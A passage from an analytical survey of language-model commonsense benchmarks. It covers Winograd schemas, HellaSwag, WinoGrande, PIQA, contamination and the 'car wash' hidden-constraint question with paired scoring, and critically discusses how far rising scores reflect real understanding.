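| Uses knowledge of pay and pizza | No | Yes | 2 of 2 |

The researchers compared 313 people with 25 models, which they tested in October and November 2025. People gave the expected answer more than 88% of the time for sentences like the one about the lawn, and 57% of the time for those like the one about pizza. People therefore distinguished the two kinds of sentence, though far from perfectly. The averages do not show whether individuals were inconsistent or whether different people consistently read the pizza sentences differently.

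Morosi and colleagues classed twelve models as following truth-table logic, including GPT-5, GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the expected answer on 11.1% of the lawn-type items and 2.8% of the pizza-type ones. Eight others, including Llama 3.3 70B, Kimi K2, Grok 4 Fast and GPT-4o-mini, treated both types as "if and only if". Llama 3.3 70B scored 97.2% on the lawn type and 16.7% on the pizza type. The remaining five fitted neither group, and one, Falcon 7B, tended to answer "yes" to everything.

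A higher score here does not necessarily mean better understanding. Llama 3.3 did well on the lawn items by using a rule that, on the pizza items, wrongly implies there is no pizza if John isn't hungry. The models that declined to say whether Paul was paid had a reasonable defense, since Mary might have paid him for another job, and "based on what Mary says" could be read as a request for strict deduction. Declining to say whether there is pizza is harder to defend, although people also did not give the expected answer on 43% of those items.

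The label "truth-table logic" may also be too strong. Under that logic, "If the match is struck, it will light" implies that a match soaked in water will light if struck. *Conditional and Modal Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024) reports that earlier models mostly rejected this inference, as people do. A model can decline to say whether Paul was paid without treating "if" as a truth table, because most accounts of "if" are compatible with Mary having paid him for something else.

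## Commonsense benchmarks and why high scores became hard to interpret

To answer the question about the pizza, a reader has to know that food in an oven does not disappear when nobody is hungry. Other tests measure this kind of everyday knowledge without also requiring the reader to work out what a speaker implies. Models scored far below people on most of these tests at first, then nearly caught up on several within a few years. Researchers disagree about how much common sense that improvement shows.

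### The trophy and the suitcase

The best-known item is a pair of sentences:

- The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too large.
- The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too small.

In the sentence "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it's too big," "it" is the trophy. If "big" is changed to "small," "it" is the suitcase. The grammar is the same in both versions, so a reader has to know how objects fit into containers to tell what "it" refers to. The computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed such pairs in 2010 as an alternative to the Turing test, and described them more fully in 2012 with Ernest Davis and Leora Morgenstern. He called them Winograd schemas after Terry Winograd, whose 1972 thesis contained the first one.

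*The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2022) lists the rules for writing a schema, two of which are meant to prevent shortcuts. One excludes "The women stopped taking the pills because they were pregnant," because pills can't be pregnant. The other excludes a sentence in which a racecar passes a school bus because "it" was going so fast, since "racecar" and "fast" often appear together in text. The test uses one randomly chosen sentence from each pair, so a program with a fixed strategy, such as always picking the nearer noun, should score only about 50%.

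Good schemas are hard to write. Davis wrote most of the early ones at about three an hour, and the standard set has only 273 sentences. The best of six systems scored 58% on 60 similar pronoun problems in 2016, at the only competition ever held. Scores then rose quickly. A version of Google's BERT reached 72.5% on the standard set in May 2019, and a version of Facebook's RoBERTa reached 90.1% that November. People score between 92% and 97% in most studies.

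### Five larger tests

Researchers wanted far more items than experts could write, so they paid online workers to write them or had programs generate part of each item. These tests differ mainly in where the wrong answer choices come from.

*CommonsenseQA* (Talmor, Herzig and colleagues, 2018) started with a concept such as "river" and three places related to it in ConceptNet, the database of everyday facts. For each place, workers wrote a question that ruled out the other two. *SocialIQA* (Sap, Rashkin and colleagues, 2019) took its wrong answers from workers who were answering a different but related question, so that right and wrong answers would be similar in style. For *PIQA* (Bisk, Zellers and colleagues, 2019), workers wrote a practical goal, a solution and a "trick" that looks similar but fails. For *WinoGrande* (Sakaguchi, Le Bras and colleagues, 2019), workers wrote pairs like the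 one about the trophy. For *HellaSwag* (Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues, 2019), a language model wrote the wrong endings.

The table gives a shortened item from each test. The Social IQa item appears in the 2022 survey *Commonsense Knowledge Reasoning and Generation with Pre-trained Language Models*.

| Test | Item | Right answer | A wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA | Where on a river can an upright cup catch water on a sunny day? | Waterfall | Bridge |
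| Social IQa | Tracy accidentally pressed against Austin in a small elevator. Why? | To squeeze into the elevator | To get flirty with Austin |
| PIQA | How do you separate egg whites from the yolk with a water bottle? | Squeeze it, press it against the yolk and release | Press it against the yolk and keep pushing |
| WinoGrande | Robert woke at 9 and Samuel at 6, so ___ had less time to get ready for school. | Robert | Samuel |
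| HellaSwag | A bearded man talks to the camera and makes faces. What does he do next? | Holds up a razor and starts shaving | Eats food on a ladder |

### Adversarial filtering

HellaSwag replaced SWAG, a 2018 test from the same group, which BERT had almost solved within months of its release. Zellers and colleagues found that BERT scored 86.7% on SWAG and 74.8% when it was given only the four endings. Machine-written endings evidently differed from human ones in ways that BERT could learn to detect.

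They tried to remove these differences with adversarial filtering, which uses a model to select items that are hard for models. For HellaSwag, it worked as follows.

1. Take a real passage, from either a video caption or a WikiHow article, and keep the text that actually came next as the right ending.
2. Have OpenAI's original GPT write many other endings.
3. Split the passages at random, and train BERT on 80% of them to tell real endings from generated ones.
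4. In the other 20%, find the generated endings that BERT easily spots and replace them with others from GPT.
5. Make a new random split, train BERT afresh and repeat until its accuracy stops falling.
6. Show the results to people and replace any generated ending that they find realistic.

The last step raised human accuracy on the video captions from about 60% to 94%. On the finished test, BERT scored 47.3% and people scored 95.6%, with 25% expected from guessing.

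WinoGrande's answers are usually just two names or objects, so there are no endings to replace. Sakaguchi and colleagues instead dropped whole items that simple classifiers could predict. They first used RoBERTa to turn each item into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents it. In each round, they trained 64 simple classifiers, each on a different random set of 10,000 embeddings, and had each one predict the answers to the remaining items. Every item e then got a score:

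score(e) = correct predictions for e / all predictions for e

If 50 classifiers made a prediction for an item and 40 were right, its score was 0.8. The researchers removed the 500 highest-scoring items, provided they scored at least 0.75, and repeated the process until fewer than 500 qualified. This reduced about 47,000 items to 12,282.

In one rejected pair, William could climb only beginner walls while Jason climbed advanced ones, because "he" was very weak (or strong). A classifier can match "weak" with "beginner" because both sound negative. It is debatable whether this is a flaw, since people presumably also connect weakness with easier walls. The filtering also often removed only one sentence of a pair, and Kocijan and colleagues counted 56% of the remaining items as unpaired. Those items lack the original safeguard against a model that favors the same answer whichever word is used.

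Filters like these become less effective as models improve. HellaSwag's filter kept wrong endings that BERT misclassified as correct, and people then removed the ones that also fooled them. The remaining endings therefore have flaws that people could detect and BERT could not, and a better model can learn to detect them. Zellers and colleagues saw this on a small scale when they built a version of the test with a smaller BERT as the filter. The larger BERT, with three times as many parameters, scored 63% on it. They expected HellaSwag to be solved eventually and proposed building a new test with each generation of models.

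### How far scores have risen

When CommonsenseQA appeared in 2018, the best model scored 55.9% and people scored 88.9%. In 2019, models scored more than 20 points below people on Social IQa. The table shows how scores on the other three tests have risen.

| Test | Best model at launch | Later scores | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| WinoGrande | 79.1% (RoBERTa, 2019) | 91.3% (a version of Google's T5, 2021); 87.5% (GPT-4, 2023) | 94.0% |
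| HellaSwag | 47.3% (BERT, 2019) | 92% (Qwen 2.5, 32 billion parameters, 2024) | 95.6% |
| PIQA | 77.1% (RoBERTa, 2019) | 86.4% (Gemma 3, 12 billion parameters, 2025) | 94.9% |

The human scores are majority votes, which are usually more accurate than the average individual, so a model could score slightly below them and still match a typical person.

The later models are not the strongest of late 2026, whose developers have less reason to report results on tests this old. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) found no reported scores for GPT-5.6 or Claude Opus 5 on MMLU or MATH-500, two older tests of general knowledge and mathematics on which top models score close to the maximum. The paper cautions that scores can be missing for other reasons, including cost. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) quotes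 a definition of a saturated test as one on which the top models' scores have reached a ceiling and are statistically indistinguishable.

### Answers without questions

Chizhov, Changalidis and colleagues (2025), in *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?*, repeated the endings-only check on HellaSwag. When they deleted the passage, an average of 68% of the models' answers stayed the same. In one comparison, all ten models correctly answered the same 18% of items without the passage. Replacing the passage with "Lorem ipsum" filler had a similar effect.

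A model can use the passage and still give the same answer it would give without it, because the ending that sounds best alone is often also the one that fits. Accuracy is therefore more informative than whether the answer changed. Qwen 2.5 scored about 92% with the passage and 70% without it. The passage clearly helped, but a model can score 70% on this test with no situation to reason about.

Length is one clue. Llama 3.2, with 1 billion parameters, was right 72% of the time when the correct ending was the longest and 59% of the time when it wasn't. The original Winograd set also has clues, even though experts wrote it. Kocijan and colleagues cite a 2018 finding that simple word associations solve 37 of its 273 sentences. In one, a tree crashes through a roof and the speaker has to get "it" repaired. Word association points to the roof because people talk about repairing roofs far more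 than trees.

On PIQA, Gemma 3 scored 77.1% without seeing the goal, almost as high as the 79.2% RoBERTa scored in 2019 on the same items with the goal. This weakens the benchmark less than it seems to, because a model that rejects a wrong answer without seeing the goal may still be using knowledge of the physical world. For example, the full version of the wrong answer about the egg says that continuing to push "creates suction", which is false whatever the goal is.

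### Faulty items

Chizhov and colleagues report that Davis's 2023 survey of more than 100 commonsense benchmarks found widespread problems with quality. To measure such problems in HellaSwag, they had Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash check all 10,042 items in the public validation set, which researchers normally use for testing.

| Problem | Share of items |
|---|---|
| Spelling or grammar errors in the passage | 30.9% |
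| Spelling or grammar errors in the right ending | 24.1% |
| Spelling or grammar errors in a wrong ending | 68.6% |
| Utterly implausible text in a wrong ending | 85.1% |
| More than one correct ending | 8.0% |
| Another ending better than the official one | 1.1% |

One wrong ending recommends using "vinyl, vinyl, vinyl, or vinyl seats" to improve the color of a car seat. A model can reject this without knowing anything about cars. These shares are the judgments of one model, Gemini, although on a sample it agreed with people about as well as people agreed with each other.

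Faults in the items can raise or lower a score. Llama 3.2 scored 62% overall, 65% on items with errors in the wrong endings, and 54% on items with errors in the correct ending. Because some items have several correct endings, a small difference between two models scoring above 90% may be weak evidence of a difference in common sense.

WinoGrande has faulty items too. In one, a waiter cannot cover round tables with square tablecloths, and the model must choose whether this is because the tables or the tablecloths "were square". The words "round" and "square" earlier in the sentence already give away the answer. *WinoWhat* (Gevers, De Marez and colleagues, 2025) removed 82 of the 1,267 validation items for problems such as bad grammar or clues from word association.

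### Test items in the training text

A model may also have been trained on the answers, which developers call contamination. The original Winograd sentences are especially exposed because they have been online for over a decade. According to Gevers and colleagues, 58.2% of them appear in RedPajama, a public collection of training text, and about 30% in another called The Pile. WinoGrande is much less exposed. Its creators kept the answers to the test set private, and one search found only 1.1% of the validation items online.

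Finding a test item in a model's training text does not show how much it raised the model's score. In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) built models to study this by inserting items from tests including WinoGrande, HellaSwag and PIQA into the training text, some once and others up to 256 times. Across the kinds of text they inserted, memorization depended on how often a passage appeared relative to the size of the training text, so a single copy of a test item matters less when the training text is very large.

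HellaSwag has a less obvious problem. Its right endings come from existing text, so a model trained on the WikiHow article may recognize the ending without having seen the test. *Gaperon* (2025) scored the WikiHow and video items separately to look for this effect. BERT did worse on the WikiHow items in 2019, while the newer models that Chizhov and colleagues tested did better on them. Familiarity with WikiHow could explain the reversal, but so could less plausible wrong endings, since Gemini flagged implausible ones in 93.3% of the WikiHow items and 67.8% of the others.

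Contamination doesn't explain everything. Chizhov and colleagues point out that models often gave the same wrong answers when the passage was missing, and memorizing the right answers would not cause that. Gevers and colleagues paraphrased WinoGrande to put the blank at the end of each sentence, and all ten models scored 6 to 12 points lower. Yet in their study, memorization had a minimal effect on scores.

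Some of that drop may come from the scoring. For the original sentences, the researchers filled the blank with each name and compared the probabilities of the words after it, which are the same in both versions. For the paraphrases, they compared the probabilities of the names themselves. A model that assigns "Robert" a higher probability than "Samuel" in general will then tend to choose Robert regardless of the sentence's meaning. Scores on these tests can vary widely for such reasons. Gemma 2, with 27 billion parameters, got 66% on the original sentences in this study but 83.7% in Google's report.

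### The case that the gains are real

Better models seem to have more commonsense knowledge. RoBERTa scored 50.4% on WinoGrande after training on 160 of its items and needed about 41,000 to reach 79.1%. GPT-4 scored 87.5% with only a few examples in its prompt. A model can't learn the quirks of a large dataset from a few examples, and OpenAI found contamination in only about 0.9% of the items it sampled. Most of GPT-4's ability must therefore have come from its general training.

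HellaSwag also offers some evidence, despite its faults. Including the passage raised accuracy by about 9 points (from 37% to 46%) for Pythia, an older model with 1 billion parameters, and by about 22 points (from 65% to 87%) for OLMo 2, which has 32 billion. The style of the endings can't explain this difference, because both models saw the same endings with and without the passage. Memorized articles could explain part of it, since the passage would also help a model recall how the article continued. Chizhov and colleagues themselves accept that HellaSwag carries some useful signal about models' abilities, but they think it mixes common sense with too much else to be used alone.

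Kocijan and colleagues doubt that such gains extend far beyond the tests. They think it was a mistake to assume that a program must resolve pronouns the way people do. They argue that a model might use the fact that small objects fit into large containers to interpret "it", but not use that fact for anything else. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter had warned Davis in 2011 that the challenge would produce clever techniques "without solving the problem of understanding whatsoever".

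Their evidence comes from models that are now several years old, so it does not show that today's models have the same weakness. But their objection applies to any score on a single kind of short question. A model that scores 95% on WinoGrande probably has a good deal of everyday knowledge, but it would take a separate test to find out whether the model uses that knowledge when someone asks about getting to a car wash.

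## Everyday questions with an unstated requirement

In February 2026, a question about a car wash spread across social media. Someone wants to wash their car, the car wash is 50 meters away, and they ask whether to walk or drive. They should drive, because the car has to be there. All four chatbots in the original post recommended walking.

The need to bring the car is a hidden constraint, an unstated practical requirement that decides the answer. Like the sentence about the trophy and the suitcase, the question depends on a fact that people rarely state, but here the model has to give advice rather than work out what "it" means.

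In *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*, written for Opper AI, a company that gives developers access to many models, Wunderlich asked each model the question and had it choose "walk" or "drive" and give its reasoning. On a single try, 11 chose "drive". When each model answered ten more times, only five chose "drive" every time: Claude Opus 4.6, Grok-4, Gemini 3 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite. Another 33 never chose it, typically explaining that 50 meters is a short distance and that walking saves fuel.

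Some correct answers were reasoned no better than the wrong ones. Perplexity's Sonar first recommended driving because walking burns calories, and producing the food to replace them causes pollution. On its next ten tries, it made the same argument but concluded "walk". Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, a small and older model, was right every time, while the much stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro was right four times out of ten. The small model may have accounted for the need to bring the car, or it may just tend to answer "drive", and one question isn't enough to tell which.

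People also found the question harder than expected. Of 10,000 people who answered it online, 71.5% chose "drive". Some of the others probably answered carelessly, but only seven of the 53 models did better.

Later models have done better, though not uniformly. In *The Carwash Test, Part II*, Horrocks reports that 34 of 89 single tries in consumer chat apps failed between March and May 2026. GPT-5.2, 5.3, 5.4 and 5.5 all recommended walking, in the same words, when reasoning was turned off. With reasoning on, all but GPT-5.4 recommended driving. Claude Opus 4.7 passed. Mistral's new default model failed in all three modes, although its predecessor had passed in two of three.

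In Opper's *If I am 50 meters away from the car wash*, GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.6 Flash, Grok 4.5 and Claude Fable 5 all chose "drive". Each model answered once, and Claude Fable 5 called the question "a classic trick question". The question had already been famous for months, so these models may have learned the answer from text about it. Testing whether they notice hidden constraints in general requires less well-known questions.

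### Beyond the car wash

*BrainBench* (Tang, 2026) contains 100 such questions in 20 categories, five in each. One category, implicit physical constraints, covers problems like the car wash. Another covers broken devices, with questions such as whether to google a fix for a dead internet connection or call the provider. Tang tested eight models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Claude Opus 4.6 in its reasoning mode did best, with 80.3%, while GPT-4o and GPT-4o Mini both scored 39.7%.

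The two hardest categories, implicit physical constraints and "wrong vantage point" (where the user couldn't see the thing in question from the suggested place), each averaged 40%. The GPT-4o models scored zero on physical constraints, which means the other six models averaged about 53%.

Reasoning modes added only 3.0 points for Claude Opus 4.6 and 3.3 for GPT-5.4. On physical constraints, reasoning raised GPT-5.4's score by 13.3 points and lowered Claude's by 6.7, but these changes reflect very few responses. Tang describes ten tries per question, yet the total of 300 responses per model implies three, or 15 responses per category, so Claude's drop amounts to one response.

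Tang calls the questions trivially easy for people but did not test any people. The car-wash result is a reason to doubt that claim, and some of the official answers are debatable. One question asks whether to walk or sail to a repair dock 100 meters away. The official answer is "sail", because the boat has to be there, but a boat that needs repairs may not be able to sail. In another question, the home internet is down, but people can often still google the problem on a phone.

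Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, wrote 500 two-option everyday questions as part of a test called TrapQA. They started from common word associations that suggest tempting wrong answers and had GPT turn them into scenarios. Claude then proofread the questions, and the researchers removed weak ones by hand. In one question, an inspector is waiting at a test pad to check a trailer's brake battery, and the user asks whether to tow the trailer there or walk over without it.

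Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro got 3.6% of these questions wrong, GPT-5.2 8.8%, Claude Sonnet 4.6 16.2%, and DeepSeek V3.2 without reasoning 36.4%. Guessing would get 50% wrong. Most models probably did well partly because these prompts include the deciding fact. The user says that the inspector needs to check the battery, whereas the user in the car-wash question doesn't say that the car has to be there to be washed.

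In *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026) made the problem harder to spot. The 1,145 questions in their SaliTrap test ask for help with something impossible, such as carrying water in a slotted spoon, and include numbers that could prompt a model to start calculating. A model passes only if it points out the problem and does not then supply a plan. Claude Opus 4.7 scored highest with 54.8%, followed by GPT-5.5 with 45.5%, and eight of the 12 models scored below 30%. These scores are a poor guide to how often models fail in ordinary use, because Wu and colleagues kept only questions that a strong model had already failed.

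### How distance affects the answer

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Says Walk*, tried to find out how much the hidden constraint affects a model's decision. They used seven open models, whose probabilities they could read directly. They varied the distance to the car wash in 14 steps from 10 meters to 100 kilometers, and calculated a score for each distance d:

s(d) = log p(walk) − log p(drive)

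The score is positive when "walk" is more probable than "drive" and negative when it is less probable. A score of 4.9, for example, means "walk" is about 130 times as probable. For comparison, the researchers asked the same question about going for coffee, which doesn't require a car.

| Model | Car wash, score at 10 m | Coffee, score at 10 m | Car wash: first distance favoring "drive" | Coffee: first distance favoring "drive" |
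|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | +12.8 | +26.7 | 1 km | 10 km |
| Qwen3-8B | +5.0 | +13.8 | 200 m | 1 km |
| Qwen3-14B | +11.8 | +17.8 | 500 m | 3 km |
| Qwen3-32B | +4.9 | +8.4 | 2 km | 5 km |
| Qwen3.5-27B | +2.4 | +6.1 | 1 km | 3 km |
| GPT-OSS-20B | +2.7 | +4.6 | 3 km | Never |
| GPT-OSS-120B | −2.1 | +0.9 | 10 m | 500 m |

A model that treated the car as essential would favor driving at every distance. Six of the seven did not. Qwen3-32B still favored walking to the car wash at 1 kilometer. The need for the car did have an effect, since every model was less inclined to walk to the car wash than to the coffee shop. But the two curves had much the same shape, with correlations between 0.80 and 0.97. Li and colleagues describe the relationship as

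s(d) for the car wash ≈ s(d) for coffee + δ

where δ is a shift toward driving, averaging between −2.0 and −10.1 depending on the model. In their account, distance sets the decision and the constraint only shifts it. They found the same pattern for filling up at a gas station and replacing a flat tire.

The correlations alone are weak evidence for this, because any two scores that fall steadily with distance will correlate strongly. The shift also wasn't constant in every model; Qwen3-8B's was −8.8 at 10 meters but averaged −4.9. And the car-wash score isn't wrong to fall with distance, since a longer trip gives a second reason to drive. The better evidence is that the score starts above zero and stays there for hundreds of meters, or even kilometers.

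In Li and colleagues' test, GPT-OSS-120B gave the right answer at every distance, largely because it had little preference for walking. Even for coffee 10 meters away, it made "walk" only about two and a half times as probable as "drive", so a small shift was enough to change its answer to "drive". In Wunderlich's test, the same model chose "drive" only once in ten tries. Li and colleagues read the probabilities immediately after the question, before the model could write any reasoning, while Wunderlich asked for reasoning too. The wording and distances also differed, so it isn't clear which change mattered.

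The constraint can also outweigh a lower price. Li and colleagues varied the price at a cheaper shop that did not offer the service the user needed. The curves with and without the constraint again had similar shapes, but the constraint shifted the curve enough that five of six models chose the right shop at every price. All these results describe only the models' answers. Researchers study how models compute those answers by reading or altering the models' internal activity.

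### Which requirements models miss

Li and colleagues built the Heuristic Override Benchmark (HOB) to see how widespread the problem is. It has 500 prompts, including 142 separate scenarios in which a hidden constraint applies. Each scenario includes a tempting reason to choose wrongly, such as a short distance or a low price. The table shows the average accuracy of 14 models on those scenarios.

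| Kind of requirement | Example | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Presence | The car must be at the car wash | 61.5% |
| Procedural | The store must be open | 81.7% |
| Scope | A gas station may not repair tires | 83.9% |
| Capability | A person can't carry a sofa on foot | 91.0% |
| Validity | A car with a flat tire isn't fit to drive | 93.3% |

Presence was the hardest kind of hidden constraint for 12 of the 14 models. GPT-5.4 scored 60.6% on presence and 99.4% on capability, while Llama 4 Scout scored 29.4% on presence and 79.4% on capability. But Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 91.1% on presence. Models differ widely on questions like the car wash one, even when they do well on other hidden constraints.

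Accuracy also rose as the tempting reason became weaker, from 70.0% to 76.1% to 84.3% across three versions of 19 scenarios. The distance experiment would predict this rise, but the rise doesn't mean that models accounted for the constraint more often. In the weak version of the car-wash item, the car wash is about two miles away, so a model that didn't account for the need to bring the car would probably still answer "drive". The strong version, as printed, includes how close the car wash is and the question of whether to walk or drive, but not that the user wants to wash a car.

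HOB also includes 141 rewritten scenarios without the constraint. In one, the user needs to pick up a gift card from the car wash, so walking is fine. Eleven of the 14 models did worse on these than on the originals, and the average fell from 84.2% to 73.9%. Some models may therefore have been right about washing the car only because they tend to recommend driving.

The rewrites are too different from the originals to establish this. Li and colleagues later checked 100 of the pairs and found only four close enough in length and wording to count as minimal pairs. They also used another model to grade the answers, and people agreed with its grades less often on the rewrites.

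### Scoring answers in pairs

Li and colleagues argue that a test should ask both whether a model follows a constraint when it holds and whether it sets the constraint aside when it doesn't. Call driving the cautious action, because it works either way. Let p_A be the probability that the model chooses it when the constraint is active, and p_R the probability that it does so when the constraint has been removed. A model can make two kinds of error:

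- **Under-activation (UA)** is missing the constraint when it applies, as when a model recommends walking to get the car washed. Its rate is 1 − p_A.
- **Over-activation (OA)** is applying the constraint when it doesn't hold, as when a model insists on driving to buy a gift card. Its rate is p_R.

Selectivity measures how much the decision changes with the constraint:

S = p_A − p_R

A model that always makes the right choice has a selectivity of 1. One that always says "drive" has a selectivity of 0, and so does one that always says "walk" or flips a coin. The paired score, which Li and colleagues call selective balanced accuracy, is the average of the model's accuracy on the two versions:

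paired score = ½ × [p_A + (1 − p_R)] = (1 + S) / 2

Most tests of hidden constraints report only p_A. We can find out how far this differs from the paired score by subtracting one from the other:

p_A − paired score = p_A − ½p_A − ½(1 − p_R)

= ½p_A − ½ + ½p_R

= ½ × [p_R − (1 − p_A)]

= ½ × (OA − UA)

Ordinary accuracy therefore overstates a model's performance when the model over-applies constraints more often than it misses them, and understates it when the reverse is true. Claude Opus 4.6 had a p_A of 1.00 and a p_R of 0.18 on Li and colleagues' paired test, so its paired score is ½ × (1.00 + 0.82), or 0.91. Because it never missed a constraint, this score is lower than its perfect ordinary accuracy by half of 0.18, or 0.09.

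### How CORE-100 works

The paired test, CORE-100, contains 100 scenarios, each with two versions that differ by a small edit. In one scenario, changing "couch" to "lamp" reverses the answer, because a person can carry a lamp but not a couch. The two versions differ by at most two words in length, so a model can't easily use length as a clue.

Li and colleagues had Claude help draft the scenarios, but people decided which to keep. They started with 141 candidates and had five trained raters judge each version. A scenario qualified only if at least four of the five preferred the same action and that action changed between versions. Raters also had to be fairly confident and find the wording natural enough. Two other people compared the versions side by side to check that only the intended fact had changed. Within a round, no rater saw more than one version of a scenario.

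The researchers lowered the required naturalness rating from 4 to 3 out of 5 after seeing the ratings, because no scenario met the original standard. They did this before testing any models, so they could not have chosen the new standard to favor a particular result. However, some of the questions sound a little artificial because of the lower standard.

Raters seem to have rejected the car wash question itself, even after a rewrite. Li and colleagues list the scenario with its HOB number among the rejected ones but do not say which version caused the problem. Wunderlich's 71.5% would fall short of the four-in-five rule, so the most famous hidden-constraint question may be less clear-cut than the ones that replaced it.

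### Results for ten models

In July 2026, ten models answered each question seven times by choosing between two labeled actions. The table lists them by paired score.

| Model | Cautious action, constraint active (p_A) | Cautious action, constraint removed (p_R) | Selectivity | Paired score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.99 | 0.12 | 0.876 | 0.938 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.96 | 0.12 | 0.843 | 0.921 |
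| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.99 | 0.17 | 0.826 | 0.913 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.00 | 0.18 | 0.816 | 0.908 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.99 | 0.19 | 0.795 | 0.897 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.94 | 0.23 | 0.714 | 0.857 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.90 | 0.25 | 0.653 | 0.826 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.87 | 0.24 | 0.637 | 0.819 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.92 | 0.31 | 0.610 | 0.805 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.80 | 0.39 | 0.410 | 0.705 |
| Human raters | 0.96 | 0.10 | 0.867 | 0.933 |

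All ten models over-applied constraints more often than they missed them, so each model's ordinary accuracy was higher than its paired score, by between 0.04 and 0.11. Claude Opus 4.6 came first by ordinary accuracy but fourth by paired score. In 81 scenarios it usually chose the right action in both versions, and in the other 19 it usually chose the cautious action both times. The order of the top few models is uncertain because the 95% confidence interval for Claude's selectivity, 0.74 to 0.89, includes the estimates for the three models above it.

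DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 0.009 above the human raters, a lead far too small to be meaningful, and the other nine models scored below them. The confidence intervals for DeepSeek R1, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 also include the raters' score, so only the bottom six models are clearly below it. The raters' score is too high because their own ratings determined which scenarios stayed in the test. The four-in-five rule alone guaranteed them a selectivity of at least 0.6. New raters would probably score somewhat lower, which would put the best models closer to people or ahead of them.

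A model that does well on these questions may still miss a problem when it isn't given two options to choose from. DeepSeek V4 Pro passed only 14.4% of Wu and colleagues' questions about impossible tasks, where it had to raise the problem itself.

Models still missed presence constraints more than any other kind. Averaged over the ten models, p_A was 0.73 on the 16 presence scenarios and between 0.92 and 1.00 on the other kinds. When the question was whether to walk or drive across the street to have new tires put on a car, the models chose "drive" only 46% of the time. Accuracy when a presence constraint applied varied widely between models. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro got every answer right, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K2.5 got 96%, GPT-5.4 got 47%, and Llama 4 Scout got 28%.

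On questions like the car wash, average under-activation was 0.27 and over-activation was 0.19, so the formula gives an ordinary accuracy about 0.04 lower than the paired score. Ordinary accuracy therefore slightly understates the average model's ability on these questions, although it overstates models' ability on the test as a whole.

A reminder helped the models that missed constraints. Li and colleagues compared a relevant clause, such as one about a couch being far too heavy to carry, with a similar clause about the color of its fabric. The relevant clause raised the share of right answers by 16 points for Llama 4 Scout and 12 for GPT-OSS-120B, but by no more than 7 for the models that already did well.

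The paired score can be criticized for treating both errors as equally bad. Someone who walks to the car wash has to go back for the car, while someone who drives to buy a gift card wastes a little fuel. A developer who mainly wants the advice to work might reasonably prefer Claude Opus 4.6, which never missed a constraint, to DeepSeek R1, which missed 4% of them. Over-activation matters more when the cautious action is expensive, such as hiring a van to move a lamp. Reporting both error rates lets readers weigh them for their own purposes.

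### Prompts that seem to help

In *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*, Jo (2026) asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 the original question, whether to walk or drive to a car wash 100 meters away. The model was wrong in all 20 tries. When instructed to set out the situation, task, action and result before answering, it was right 85% of the time. Jo argues that stating the goal first makes the model account for the need to have the car there. Describing the user's car and where it was parked raised accuracy only to 30%.

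This kind of improvement can disappear when the instructions are part of a longer prompt. In *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026), the same instructions worked in all 100 tries with Claude Sonnet 4.6. Inside two longer prompts of the kind a company might use in a product, they worked in 0 of 20 tries with one and 6 of 20 with the other. Both studies asked only the version of the question in which driving is correct, so the instructions could have made the model more likely to say "drive" in general.

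Li and colleagues used CORE-100 to check for this. They tested four models with three prompts, which asked the model to reason step by step, list the conditions for reaching the goal, or break the goal into steps or resources. Only one of the 12 comparisons showed a statistically reliable gain after correction for the number of tests. Breaking down the goal raised DeepSeek R1's selectivity by 0.041, from an already high 0.843. Six of the 12 estimates were negative.

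A fourth prompt, analyzed separately, shows how ordinary accuracy can hide harm. It told models to imagine that the most prominent resource or place in the question was unavailable. DeepSeek R1's accuracy barely changed when the constraint applied, but its over-activation rose by 0.31 and its selectivity fell from 0.84 to about 0.53.

The prompt that asked for a list of conditions raised GPT-5.4's HOB score from 65.8% to 74.8% under a rule that required ten correct answers out of ten, but it lowered the model's selectivity on CORE-100 by 0.044. Paired scoring doesn't fully explain the disagreement, because GPT-5.4 improved on HOB questions both with and without the constraint. The two tests also use different questions, answer formats and grading methods. For Llama 4 Scout, the HOB total was misleading because it rose by 6.6 points while the model's score fell by 9.9 points on the questions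 where the constraint applied.

### An error in grading

Li and colleagues also found that a model used as a judge can wrongly make other models seem to over-apply constraints. They had GPT-5.4 grade 480 CORE-100 responses whose choices they already knew, including 120 to versions without the constraint. Under one set of instructions, the judge saw the question, the correct answer and the response, and it graded all 480 correctly.

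Under the other set, the judge also saw a description of the constraint from the original version, such as that a drive-through requires a vehicle. It still graded every response correctly when the constraint applied. But it marked as wrong 95 of the 96 correct responses to versions without the constraint. A researcher who relied on those grades would conclude that the models almost never set a constraint aside when it doesn't apply.

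The judge's instructions were partly to blame, since they described a requirement that no longer held. This problem did not affect the CORE-100 scores, because a simple program read each model's choice of A or B. HOB's judge, a different model, was told when the constraint had been removed. Even so, two people who regraded a sample of its decisions agreed with it on only 87% and 75% of those items, compared with at least 89% of the rest.

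## Missing knowledge or unused knowledge

A model that recommends walking to the car wash may lack the fact that the car has to be there, or it may have the fact and fail to apply it. The difference matters to developers because more training can supply a missing fact, while a better prompt may be enough to make a model apply a fact it already has.

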